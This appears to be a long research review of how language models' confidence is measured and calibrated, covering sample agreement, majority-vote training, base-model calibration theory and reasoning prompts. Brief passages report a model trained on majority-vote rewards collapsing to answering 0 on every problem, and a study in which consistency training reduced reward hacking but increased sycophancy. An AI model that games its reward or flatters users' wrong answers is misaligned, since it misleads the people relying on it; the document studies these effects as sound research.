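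| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Average of both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement with stated confidence over two samples ranked answers better than using either signal alone over eight. This is probably partly because two responses can only agree or disagree, so every question on which they agree has an agreement rate of 1. Stated confidence helps separate those questions. The exact weighting of the two signals made little difference.

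Zollo and colleagues found a much higher AUROC for agreement, partly because they used 100 samples and scored one ordinary response rather than the majority answer. An ordinary response is sometimes an outlier that few other samples match, which makes it easy to identify as doubtful. Majority voting discards those outliers, so the remaining errors are harder to detect.

Del and colleagues measured only how well the signals ranked answers, so their results don't show that the average of the two signals is calibrated. The signals' performance also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K, agreement had an AUROC of only 0.597 even with eight samples. On the AIME competition problems, agreement over two samples had an average AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.672 for stated confidence over two samples, but there were only 60 problems.

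### How many samples are worth paying for

Sampling $K$ traces takes about $K$ times as many tokens as sampling one. If a trace averages 10,000 tokens, an agreement rate from ten samples takes 100,000 tokens per question. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens for a single sample. Running the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the token count.

The benefit of each extra sample falls quickly. Suppose the user fixes an answer with marginal probability $p$ and estimates $p$ from $K$ new samples. If $c$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the expected squared error of the confidence is

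$$\mathbb E\bigl[(\hat p-c)^2\bigr]=(p-c)^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{K}.$$

Only the second term depends on the number of samples. It is at most 0.05 with five samples, 0.0125 with 20 and 0.0025 with 100. The first term comes from the difference between how often the model gives an answer and whether that answer is right, which taking more samples does not change.

Lyu and colleagues varied the number of samples for GPT-3.5-turbo and found that the Brier score fell sharply at first and usually levelled off after 15 to 20 samples. They recommend three to five samples when the budget is limited. Wang and colleagues similarly found that five or ten samples gave most of the gain in accuracy.

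Shortening the traces is another way to fit more samples into a fixed number of tokens. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort with the same total number of tokens, and agreement ranked answers markedly better at low effort. They compared only the quality of the ranking, and a user may still need the longer traces to get the right answer. Zollo and colleagues train a predictor of agreement in advance, so that everyday use requires only one response per question.

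## When sampled traces agree on a wrong answer

Sampled traces can agree on a wrong answer because they all come from one model reading the same question, so they can share a mistake. The model may recall the same wrong fact in every trace, or it may misread the question. For example, a model that reads the question about Natalia's clips as asking only about May will keep answering 24. If a question is ambiguous, the model may choose one reading every time while the answer key uses the other.

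### Why more samples don't help

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the error of a majority vote into two parts, for questions with two possible answers. Let $B$ be 1 if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V_m$ be the probability that a vote over $m$ samples happens to return the other answer. The probability that the vote is wrong is then

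$$U_m=B+(1-2B)\,V_m.$$

As $m$ grows, $V_m$ falls exponentially but $B$ stays the same.

Suppose that on each of 100 questions, a model gives its most likely answer 80% of the time, and that this answer is right on 60 questions and wrong on the other 40.

| Samples per question | Wrong votes on the 60 | Wrong votes on the 40 | Accuracy of the vote | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 32.0 | 0.560 | 1.000 |
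| 5 | 3.5 | 37.7 | 0.588 | 0.814 |
| 25 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 0.600 | 0.800 |

With 25 samples, the sampling error has almost disappeared, but agreement is still 0.20 higher than accuracy. That gap comes entirely from the 40 questions where the samples agree on a wrong answer. If the most likely answer had been right on 90 questions, the same agreement of 0.80 would have understated accuracy. The votes look identical in both cases, so distinguishing them requires labelled questions.

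### An audit of agreement on hard questions

Ding's audit measured how often samples show high agreement on a wrong answer. In a graduate computer science course, 53 people ran three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and the full GPT-4.1) on GPQA Diamond and AIME. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, collecting 265,000 samples on 394 questions. Each person compared either nano with mini, mini with the full model, or mini with and without a prompt to reason first.

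The audit scores single responses and majority answers separately. If 20 of 50 samples give the right answer, the accuracy of single responses is 0.4 regardless of how the other 30 are distributed. The majority answer is right if those 30 are spread evenly over three wrong options, but wrong if they all give the same one. Ding treats the correctness of the majority answer as the main measure because that is the answer a voting system returns.

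The rank correlation between how much the sampled traces agreed and whether the majority answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. The table shows the GPQA results.

| Model | Average agreement | Majority accuracy | Rank correlation | Share of results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 50% |
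| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 77% | 48% |

The full GPT-4.1's sampled answers agreed with each other most often, but the model was slightly less accurate than mini. Its agreement rate had an ECE of 0.41, the highest of any setting on GPQA. The course runs didn't record model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 GPQA questions. The full model's answers again agreed more often than mini's (0.89 against 0.82), and the majority answer was correct 48% of the time for both models.

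Many of these errors recurred across prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1's sampled traces agreed strongly on a wrong answer for every person who ran the question, even though each person wrote their own prompt. However, an average of only 2.5 people ran each question in each setting. Some questions also appear to be ambiguous or to have incorrect answer keys.

Most of the audit's runs didn't ask the model to reason, and the runs that did had the lowest error rate among high-agreement answers. A smaller test sampled each of three Claude models, which reason internally, ten times on each of 48 GPQA questions. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, 43% were wrong for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. Opus had the highest agreement, at 0.94, but was less accurate than Sonnet (58% against 63%).

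Models from different companies also made the same mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, or 71%. Ding estimated that they would match 38% of the time by chance, given how often each model chooses each letter when it is wrong. Haiku matched GPT-4.1's wrong answer on 10 of 15 questions, also well above chance. Opus did so on 6 of 12, too few to rule out coincidence. Agreement between different companies' models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

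### Training a model on its own majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on questions without an answer key. It works like RLVR, except that it rewards a response for matching the most common answer among the samples instead of the correct one. The average reward on a question is the agreement rate, so the model can increase it without getting more answers right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is true. Once agreement is close to 1 on every question, it no longer helps to separate right answers from wrong ones, just as at temperature 0.

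*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case. After 846 training steps on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 to two unrelated problems, one about a sugar solution and one about a wheel. The traces contained the right answers, but every sample ended with 0 and earned the full reward.

Accuracy often still improves, at least at first. One reason is that most of the rewards can be correct even when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose 4 of 20 samples give the most common answer, which is wrong, and one gives the right answer. Those five samples are rewarded incorrectly, but the other 15 are wrong and correctly get no reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a case in which only 37% of the most common answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

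Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, give a second reason. Each training step combines the updates from hundreds of questions. They found that the errors from wrong majority answers pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out, while the useful parts of the updates added up. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps, once with majority-vote rewards and once with true answers. On MATH-500, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single responses by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from true answers. It raised the accuracy of a vote over 64 samples only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true answers raised it to 84.5%.

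In the same experiment, agreement became a less reliable sign of correctness under majority-vote rewards. On the training questions, the average agreement rate started 0.09 above the share of correct samples. The gap grew to 0.15 with these rewards but stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 when rewards were based on the true answers. Rewarding correct answers can also make samples less varied, but it doesn't reward agreement on a wrong answer.

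Training repeatedly on a small set of questions gives the errors more chance to build up. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) trained models on the benchmarks themselves and tracked each problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 77.2% to 81.0% on MATH-500, mostly because it became more consistent on problems it could already solve. It got worse on 13.8% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.6% that it previously couldn't. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 43.9% to 52.1%, while 53.8% of problems got worse. These two Llama results are hard to reconcile, because the final votes on the problems that got worse were almost always wrong. The 52.1% may have been measured earlier in training.

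Longer training can reverse the gains. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that accuracy on new questions first rose and then collapsed, just as the agreement reward jumped. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. Sampling more responses per question doesn't prevent the collapse, and in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) it made the collapse happen sooner.

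In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how majority-vote training affects calibration. They measured confidence by the average token probability over the whole response, not by agreement among sampled traces. The table compares Qwen3-8B-Base before and after training on a separate set of mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
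| MATH-500 | 60.6 → 78.2 | 0.911 → 0.962 | 0.305 → 0.180 |
| AMC | 42.5 → 57.2 | 0.912 → 0.952 | 0.487 → 0.380 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.8 → 12.1 | 0.911 → 0.943 | 0.773 → 0.822 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3 → 7.5 | 0.912 → 0.937 | 0.778 → 0.862 |

Confidence rose on all four benchmarks. ECE fell on the two easier ones only because accuracy rose more than confidence did. ECE rose on the AIME problems, where accuracy fell.

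A model can also become overconfident by training on its own answers without any vote. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions without reasoning, trained it on those answers, and repeated this for five rounds. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the option letters on a separate multiple-choice test. Accuracy barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but confidence, which was calibrated at the start, rose to 4.9 percentage points above accuracy. Among the most confident fifth of answers, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

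Most of this came from training twice on each answer, and the rest from a sampling rule that excluded unlikely tokens. Training once on unrestricted samples has no effect on average, because each answer appears in proportion to its existing probability. Majority-vote rewards, by contrast, favour the most common answer by design.

Test-time reinforcement learning is one form of consistency training, which rewards or selects similar outputs across samples or prompts. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven such methods to 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but tended to increase sycophancy, such as confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. The study didn't measure calibration, but it shows that making a model more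 consistent can reinforce a stable error.

### Detecting and correcting shared errors

Comparing several models can expose errors that one model repeats. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's uncertainty by how much its responses differ in meaning from those of other models. This score is high when one model always gives the same wrong answer but the others give different answers.

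One study compared two responses from each of five small models with ten responses from one model, keeping the total number of samples equal. Using five models raised the average AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, but the gain on GSM8K was small. On SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, cross-model comparison raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AUROC measures ranking, not calibration. The method also misses errors that all the models share, and shared errors are more likely if the models learned from similar data.

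*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a check that takes less compute. A second model reads the first model's answer once, and the check measures how improbable the text is under the second model. This needs no extra samples and works best when the first model is confidently wrong.

Changing the prompt can reveal errors that depend on how a question is presented. Ding put the options of 48 GPQA questions in two new orders and drew 50 samples for each order. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Some of the agreement within a single order therefore came from the position of the options. Pooling samples from several orders would reveal these cases as disagreement. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) found that, for small models, asking again with the options shifted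 was a better use of one extra run than asking a lower-precision copy of the model. Neither change helps if the model makes the same error under every prompt.

Labelled questions can also be used to correct the agreement rate directly. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces each agreement score with the accuracy observed at that score. In Ding's GPQA results, this would give an average confidence of 0.52 to the GPT-4.1 answers with at least 80% agreement. That matches their accuracy but, like any recalibration, doesn't show which answers are wrong.

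Further training can make such a correction out of date. In one test, Sumit and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on reference answers, then applied a correction fitted before that training. The ECE of the model's option-letter probabilities was 0.247. They lowered it to 0.057 without new labels by adjusting the probabilities to restore the average entropy of the calibrated starting model. This works when training has mainly changed a model's overall confidence.

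## Why calibration can emerge without reasoning and fail with it

Agreement between samples greatly overstates accuracy in some models but barely in others. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that agreement is well calibrated in base models that answer immediately, although nobody trains those models to report a confidence. Their proposed explanation implies that calibration can fail once a model reasons before answering.

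### Calibration over answers instead of tokens

A base model learns to predict tokens, but its users care about answers. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are three different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define a collapsing function $B$, which takes a question $x$ and a response $z$ and returns one of a finite set of answer classes. The probability of class $k$ is the total probability of all the responses in it:

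$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k}p(z\mid x)$$

This is the marginal answer probability, with answers grouped by meaning.

Let $k^*$ be the most likely class and $c=\pi_x(k^*)$ its probability, which the agreement rate estimates. With $y$ for the reference response, the model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if

$$\Pr\bigl(B(x,y)=k^*\mid c\bigr)=c.$$

Among questions where a model assigns its most likely answer a probability of 0.7, that answer should be right 70% of the time. A model may meet this condition for one set of questions or one way of grouping answers and fail it for another.

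### Why miscalibration costs a model some loss

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p(y\mid x)$ over the training text. Suppose that on some group of questions a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7, but the answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by shifting probability away from every response in the top class until the class total is 0.6. This multiplies the probability of each response in that class by 0.6/0.7 and of every other response by 0.4/0.3. With natural logarithms, the average saving per question is

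$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx 0.023.$$

The general version of this change multiplies the probability of every response in the top class by $e^{\tau(c)}$ and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The function $\tau$ assigns each confidence level a number between −1 and 1, and in the example $\tau(0.7)$ is about −0.44. Writing $\tilde p_\tau$ for the reweighted model, Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated if and only if

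$$\mathbb E\bigl[-\log p(y\mid x)\bigr]\le\mathbb E\bigl[-\log\tilde p_\tau(y\mid x)\bigr]\quad\text{for every }\tau.$$

A model is calibrated exactly when no reweighting of its top answers based on its confidence in them would reduce its loss.

The proof is short for a single confidence level. Let $r$ be 1 if the top answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Reweighting by $t=\tau(c)$ changes the loss on a question by

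$$-t\,r+\log\bigl(1-c+c\,e^{t}\bigr).$$

At $t=0$, the slope of this expression is $c-r$. Averaged over all questions with the same $c$, the slope is confidence minus accuracy. If the two differ, a small step in one direction lowers the loss. Otherwise the slope is zero and, because the expression is convex, no step helps.

Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated if and only if reweighting could reduce its loss only slightly. Small calibration errors add very little to the loss. If accuracy were 0.68 instead of 0.60 in the example above, correcting the confidence would reduce the loss by only about 0.001 per question, so training puts little pressure on the model to remove the last few points of error.

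This link between loss and calibration may also explain why base models are less overconfident than the image classifier that Guo and colleagues studied. Developers usually stop training a language model before its loss on new data starts to rise, but they often keep training a classifier as long as its error rate is falling, even if its loss is rising.

### What the model must predict before it writes

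The theorem doesn't show that training will find a useful reweighting. A language model can change the probability of an answer only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens. Let $g_i$ be the probability of ending on the top answer given the first $i$ tokens of the response. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the model must multiply the probability of each possible $i$-th token by

$$1+\bigl(e^{\tau(c)}-1\bigr)\,g_i$$

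and then rescale. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 0.7 as the capital of France and needs to lower it to 0.6. Its response can begin in three ways:

| First token | Chance of ending on Paris | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0.857 |
| The | 0.7 | 1 |
| Rome | 0 | 1.333 |

"The" keeps its probability because it gives no information about which city will follow. The model instead makes the correction when it reaches the city's name. For a question like this, the model can plausibly work out from the question alone which answers it is likely to give and how often.

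Reasoning makes this much harder. In the earlier example about Natalia's clips, 70% of the traces end on 72 and 30% on 24. To lower the probability of 72 to 0.6, the model has to change its next-step probabilities where the two paths split. Once the working points to 72 and the chance of ending there is 0.99, the formula multiplies the probability of the token "72" by 0.994, barely changing it. The model must therefore predict, before doing the working, which answer it will probably reach, how probable that answer is, and how each possible next step would change that probability. Nakkiran and colleagues note that reasoning is useful because it leads to answers the model could not have produced immediately.

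The model needs to predict only its own answers, whether or not they are right. The full argument has several steps, and the evidence for them varies:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is semantically calibrated exactly when no reweighting of its top answers lowers the loss | Proved |
| Pretraining already makes any loss-reducing change that the model could easily learn | Assumed; earlier work proves a weaker result |
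| A model that can predict its own answer distribution can easily learn the reweighting | Conjectured; the proof covers only whether a small circuit could compute it |
| A base model that can predict its answer distribution from the question is semantically calibrated | Conjectured and tested by experiment |

The assumption about pretraining has to hold for each kind of question separately, because a model could have a low overall loss on its training text and still be miscalibrated on arithmetic. The circuit proof shows that the reweighting is simple to compute for a model that already has the values of $g_i$, but it doesn't show that a model would learn it in training.

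Under this theory, base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Training on rewards or human preferences can break calibration, because the theorem depends on cross-entropy loss and those methods optimise something else. Reasoning can also break it, because the model can't predict its answer in advance. The theory doesn't determine whether either will break calibration, or whether the model would become overconfident or underconfident.

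### More than 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the predictions on base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Using prompts with five examples, they asked the models for a short answer, a full sentence or, on the mathematics datasets only, a reasoning trace followed by an answer. For each question they drew 50 samples at temperature 1 and compared the agreement rate with the correctness of the most common answer. They scored calibration with a smoothed version of ECE, which averages over nearby confidence values instead of sorting them into bins.

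Nearly all the base models that answered directly, including models with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated on all four datasets. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, and answering in full sentences gave much the same results as giving short answers. The table shows the calibration errors of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct.

| Model | Version | Short answer | Sentence | Reasoning |
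|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 |
| | Post-trained | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| | Post-trained | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 |
| | Post-trained | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The base models' results closely match the predictions. Their calibration error is at most 0.031 when they answer directly and at least 0.202 when they reason first, so mathematics itself isn't the cause of the miscalibration. In the post-trained versions, reasoning greatly reduced the error instead. Errors near 0.95 on short answers mean that the model gave almost the same answer every time and was almost always wrong. Errors this large suggest that problems with the answer format may have contributed.

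Post-training usually combines several methods, so comparing a base model with its final version doesn't show which method worsened calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues separated two of them in models descended from Mistral-7B. The base model and a version given only supervised post-training, both trained with cross-entropy loss, were better calibrated than a version further trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. This result fits the theory but comes from only one family of models. In the preprint's abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to reinforcement learning, whereas in the version published at ICLR 2026 they refer more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures". The broader wording fits the evidence better, except that supervised instruction tuning did little harm to calibration in the Mistral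 comparison.

### Underconfidence from weak majorities

Base models that reasoned were underconfident on both mathematics datasets. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a weak majority.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a solution has ten steps and a model sampling at temperature 1 gets each step right 95% of the time. About 60% of the traces then reach the right answer, and errors in the rest lead to many different wrong answers. In a majority vote over 50 traces, the right answer almost always wins, so accuracy is close to 1 while the agreement rate is about 0.6. That rate is too low as a measure of confidence in the majority answer, though it would be correct as an estimate of a single trace's expected accuracy.

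Moving the right answer's probability from 0.6 towards 1 would reduce loss by up to 0.51 per question, more than 20 times the reduction in the first example. Yet the error remains after training. The theory's explanation is that a base model can't favour traces that lead to 72 before it can identify 72 as the answer traces usually reach.

Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct. The theory doesn't explain this difference. A likely reason is that errors on easy problems are mostly scattered slips, while on hard problems many traces contain the same mistake. In an extreme case, Bahuguna found that on the GPQA Diamond questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Llama's figure was lower than its accuracy on the questions with low agreement.

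### Can a model learn to predict its own answers?

The theory also implies that a base model should be well calibrated if it can easily learn to predict its own answer distribution from the question. Researchers can test this prediction without an answer key. Nakkiran and colleagues tested it with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights they trained without changing the original model.

They sampled 50 responses to each GSM8K question, extracted the final answers, and trained the adapter to produce those answers immediately. For a model that normally reasons, the adapter had to skip the working and go straight to the answer the model would have reached, right or wrong. They then measured how far the adapter's predictions $p_\phi$ were from the model's real answer distribution on 2,000 questions they had set aside:

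$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_x\,\|\,p_\phi)=\mathbb E_{k\sim\pi_x}\bigl[-\log p_\phi(k\mid x)\bigr]-H(\pi_x)$$

The first term is the adapter's loss, and $H(\pi_x)$ is the entropy of the model's answers, the lowest loss any predictor could achieve. Suppose the model answers 72 on 70% of its tries and 24 on the rest. An adapter that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. The entropy is 0.611, so the gap is 0.082. Subtracting the entropy matters because varied answers are not necessarily hard to predict. An adapter that learned the 70/30 split exactly would have a gap of 0.

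The experiment tested five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with each of the three response styles. Models whose answers the adapter predicted well also had low calibration errors. The largest gaps and calibration errors came from the models that reasoned and from the smallest model when it answered in full sentences.

These 15 results come from one model family and one dataset. Most of the correlation reflects the difference between reasoning and answering directly, so any other effect of reasoning on calibration could produce the same pattern. The short-answer condition is also an easy test, because the adapter only has to imitate what the model already does. The smallest model's full-sentence answers are more informative, because both prediction and calibration failed there without any reasoning. A stronger test would check whether, within the reasoning condition,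 calibration is better on questions where the model can predict its answer before reasoning.

### Later evidence on post-training

Post-trained models usually receive their questions in a chat format, which base models don't use, so the format itself might be what harms calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two effects on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. They used the token probabilities of the four option letters, without reasoning, and obtained these ECEs:

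| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, same prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Instruction tuning made calibration worse in all six pairs, even with the same prompt, and the chat format worsened it further by a smaller amount. For a one-letter answer, the token probability equals the marginal answer probability, so the result is directly relevant to the theory. It doesn't show which stage of instruction tuning was responsible.

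The base models' good calibration did not extend to stated confidence. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the same base models to give a percentage for each option in turn, the ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.52. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory covers only the distribution of sampled answers and gives no reason to expect a model to be able to describe that distribution in words.

Commercial models can be poorly calibrated by the agreement measure. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) drew 50 samples per question from five commercial models on three sets of factual and expert-level questions. Across the 15 combinations of model and question set, the ECE of the agreement rate ranged from 0.18 to 0.69. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average agreement of 0.835 but an accuracy of 0.482. Nakkiran and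 colleagues had found base models well calibrated on the same benchmark, but the 2026 study had no base versions of the commercial models, so it can't show how much of the overconfidence came from post-training.

To check how much the agreement rate's upward bias mattered, Wang and colleagues chose the winning answer from 25 samples and measured its share in the other 25. This lowered the ECE in every combination, but always by less than 0.02, far too little to explain the overconfidence. The bias also can't explain why Nakkiran and colleagues' reasoning base models were underconfident, since it inflates confidence. But it could account for a noticeable part of the errors of 0.02 to 0.03 in base models that answered directly.

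### Where the theory stops

The theory applies to questions like those in the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, where the answer people often write may be false. The theory is also about answers sampled at temperature 1, which come from the distribution that pretraining fits. Lowering the temperature usually makes sampled answers agree more, which could reduce the underconfidence of reasoning base models but make a calibrated model overconfident. *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* examines how temperature affects this kind of calibration.

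Good calibration can also occur outside the conditions of the theory. Zollo and colleagues tested reasoning-trained models and found that agreement between samples was well calibrated on mathematics, even though the models reasoned and had gone through extensive post-training. Being able to foresee the answer may therefore be enough for calibration in a base model, but it isn't necessary for calibration in general. Training can also target calibration directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a reward designed to make agreement between samples reflect correctness.

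If base models are better calibrated, they might supply the confidence for their post-trained versions. *BaseCal* (2026) does this by using the base model to score the post-trained model's answer. It had the best calibration of the label-free methods in 29 of 30 comparisons, though its average ECE was still 0.164. But Zollo and colleagues found that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated on the answers of reasoning-trained models. We would expect this if the base model is given the trace before it scores the answer, because any model that predicts text well will assign a probability close to 1 to the conclusion the trace reaches.

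## How prompting for reasoning changes the calibration of instruction-tuned models

An instruction-tuned model can be tested with and without a prompt to reason, which keeps its training fixed across the comparison. Reasoning usually makes the answers more accurate and raises the probability of the answer tokens. Stated confidence often changes little because it is already high. Whether calibration improves depends largely on how much accuracy rises. Even when calibration improves, the confidence can become less useful for finding wrong answers.

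### Three changes behind one calibration error

When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. The effect of reasoning on ECE is therefore

$$\Delta\mathrm{ECE}=\Delta(\text{average confidence})-\Delta(\text{accuracy}).$$

Higher accuracy lowers the ECE and higher confidence raises it. Discrimination can also change, but it isn't part of the ECE formula. Across the nine text models that Li and colleagues tested, ECE and AUROC were almost uncorrelated (−0.147).

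Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions with and without reasoning, and only ever reports two levels of confidence under each prompt:

| Prompt | Confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.90 | 50 | 40 |
| | 0.70 | 50 | 20 |
| Reasoning | 0.98 | 80 | 69 |
| | 0.93 | 20 | 16 |

| Measure | Direct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Average confidence | 0.80 | 0.97 |
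| ECE | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.141 |
| AUROC | 0.708 | 0.539 |

Accuracy rises by 0.25 and confidence by 0.17, so the ECE falls by 0.08. The Brier score also improves because there are fewer errors. But the AUROC drops almost to chance level. Checking the 50 less confident direct answers finds 30 of the 40 errors. Checking the 20 less confident answers given after reasoning finds only 4 of the 15 errors, while checking 20 at random would find 3 on average.

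### Token probability on multiple-choice questions

The main comparison for token probability is *Multiple Choice Questions* by Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025). They ran seven models on MMLU, which has more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. They compared a prompt for only the letter of the answer with a prompt to think through at least three steps first. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter.

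Reasoning raised accuracy overall and raised average confidence in all seven models. Confidence rose for both right and wrong answers, but more for wrong ones. This fits the implicit answer conditioning that Welch and colleagues found in vision-language models, where an answer looks nearly certain because the reasoning trace has already reached it.

Confidence rose more for wrong answers partly because right answers started with higher confidence and had less room to rise. The narrower gap also doesn't prove that confidence became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. If confidence goes from 0.90 to 0.99 for every right answer and from 0.60 to 0.95 for every wrong one, the right answers still all rank above the wrong ones.

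Reasoning also changes which answers are wrong. To account for this, Fu and colleagues also measured calibration on only the questions where both prompts led to the same answer. Accuracy on those questions is identical, so any change in ECE must come from the confidence values.

| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, reasoning | Same answer, direct | Same answer, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
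| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Across all questions, reasoning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of five models and lowered it for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. On questions where reasoning left the answer unchanged, ECE rose for all seven models, though only slightly for the two OpenAI models and Gemma, so the change in confidence alone made calibration worse. The OpenAI models' lower overall ECE therefore came from the questions where reasoning changed their answers.

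Prompting for reasoning raised confidence in nearly every subject, most of all in science. In subjects that need little reasoning, such as history and moral disputes, accuracy hardly changed or even fell, while confidence in wrong answers still rose markedly. Even a poor reasoning trace can raise confidence. In one example, a model was asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its trace listed all four as symptoms, including bradycardia (a slow heartbeat), but the model still chose bradycardia. This answer was correct, and its probability was about 10 percentage points higher than without the trace.

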